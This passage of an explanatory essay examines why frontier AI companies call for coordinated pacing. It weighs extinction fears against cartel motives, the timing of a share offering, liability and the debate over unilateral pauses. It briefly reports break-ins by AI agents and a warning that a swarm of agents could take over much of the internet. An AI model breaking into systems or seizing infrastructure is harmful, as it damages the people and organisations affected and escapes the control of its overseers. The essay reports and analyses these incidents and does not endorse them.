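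Developers have also continued to raise money. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that xAI raised $20 billion to speed up its AI development and infrastructure. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public on 19 November. A company that meant to stop soon would have little use for this much money, but a company would need it if it were caught in a race or simply expected to make a fortune.

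### Other reasons to slow down

Critics see several motives for the calls for pacing that are unrelated to extinction. The most cynical is that the companies want a cartel. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that leading AI companies lose money partly because each must keep spending to avoid being overtaken. If they slowed down together, they could spend less without losing their positions, while expensive rules kept out newcomers and free, downloadable models. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) likewise suggests that an endless, costly race may not be the best sales pitch.

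A cartel and a safety agreement look alike from outside because in both, rivals accept limits that none would accept alone and need a way to catch cheating. The magazine compares Amodei's evaluators to the published fares that let nineteenth-century railways check that nobody was undercutting the agreed price. Amodei promises that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage". That promise could be meant to reassure investors and rivals, or it could reflect a wish to limit competition.

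A better test is whether the rules would bind the companies that propose them. A wait of 60 to 90 days after each new model would most burden whoever trains the most advanced models, which makes it an odd choice for a company trying to protect its lead. Licences and audits that only a rich company could afford would fit the cartel explanation better. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes Amodei's concern is genuine but still sees a set of proposals that all benefit Anthropic. He notes that bank supervisors have power because governments require them to be there. Evaluators whom a company invites in, and who may hope to work for it one day, have much less. Mowshowitz reports that the companies have not yet given evaluators fully "employee-like" access, partly to protect trade secrets.

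Karpf also thinks that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". The timing was convenient for Anthropic. According to The Next Web, the company confidentially filed the papers for its share offering on 1 June, called for a coordinated slowdown four days later, and released its most capable public model four days after that. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, adds that the pretraining delay was not news on 30 November. Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October had already listed a delay of more than a month as a business risk. The same delay was presented as an example of leadership after the company had sold its shares.

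Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, so if Amodei wanted to impress investors, he may have succeeded. But index funds also had to buy the stock that day, as Tech Trenches explains, so nobody knows how much of the rise came from the essay. The rise still weakens the argument that the delay was a sacrifice, because it made Anthropic's shareholders richer.

Outsiders cannot check the dates, because only Anthropic knows when it had planned to start. Tech Trenches still believes that the company rescheduled something, because a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences. Selling shares therefore made the claim more credible as well as more useful.

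The law gives AI companies another reason for caution. A company that expected lawsuits over its agents' break-ins would want a record of pauses, audits and reassigned engineers to show that it had taken care. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the commission could do much more to hold the industry liable. Amodei does not ask for immunity in return for regulation, as companies would if they supported it only to protect themselves from such cases. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, he wants to keep existing liability in full and says that obeying a new AI law should not protect a company from being sued. But he wants companies to pay only when they have failed to take reasonable care, a weaker standard than the strict liability Weil proposes.

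Fear of a smaller disaster is the motive hardest to separate from fear of extinction. Amodei warns in his September essay that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might take over much of the internet, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. All the proceeds from Anthropic's share offering would cover only part of that. A disaster on this scale could bankrupt the company responsible while leaving its staff alive, so its owners would have a strong reason to prevent one even if they gave no thought to human extinction.

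Most of the pauses followed break-ins that could be small versions of this disaster, and the companies resumed or released something new within weeks. Companies worried mainly about the next accident would be expected to act this way, but so might companies that fear extinction and can find warning signs of it only in smaller failures. The two motives should lead to different decisions if a company ever has a system that behaves well in every test but still seems too dangerous to build on. The November delay may be a step toward such a case, but Anthropic intends to train the model.

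### Pausing to see who follows

The companies say they are trapped, and one of them could test this by stopping for a while and watching what the others do. This idea became part of a wider argument in the autumn of 2026, after the writer Scott Alexander criticised the slogan "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", or SURA. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander supports a global pause but thinks campaigners put too much weight on getting individual people and companies to stop. Mowshowitz replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

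Alexander wants to keep open a plan in which the more careful companies build powerful AI first, use their lead to make it safer, and release it only when a reckless rival is about to catch up. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that this is no different from an open bid for dominance, since both kinds of company race ahead believing they are the good ones. Until the leader reached the point where it had promised to slow down, an observer couldn't tell its conduct from that of a company that never intended to slow down.

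Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests that a leading company could announce that it had stopped research on more capable models, defining the pause in whatever way suited its own teams. It would move people to safety work and products instead of dismissing them, and would resume the research if nobody else paused.

In a coordination game, such a pause could be worthwhile. In the earlier game with a prize of 30, 26 per cent confidence in the other developer was enough to justify care, so a pause that raised a rival's confidence from 20 to 30 per cent would lead it to choose care. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rival would use the time to catch up, but the company that paused would at least learn which game it was in.

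It is hard to decide what counts as following a pause. A rival might announce one and keep working in secret, or might slow down because it had run out of chips. Irving thinks companies rarely act on such ambiguous evidence, so a conditional pause might be no easier to arrange than an unconditional one. Anthropic's present delay avoids this problem only because it ends when Anthropic is satisfied with its own safety work, whether or not anyone else has slowed down.
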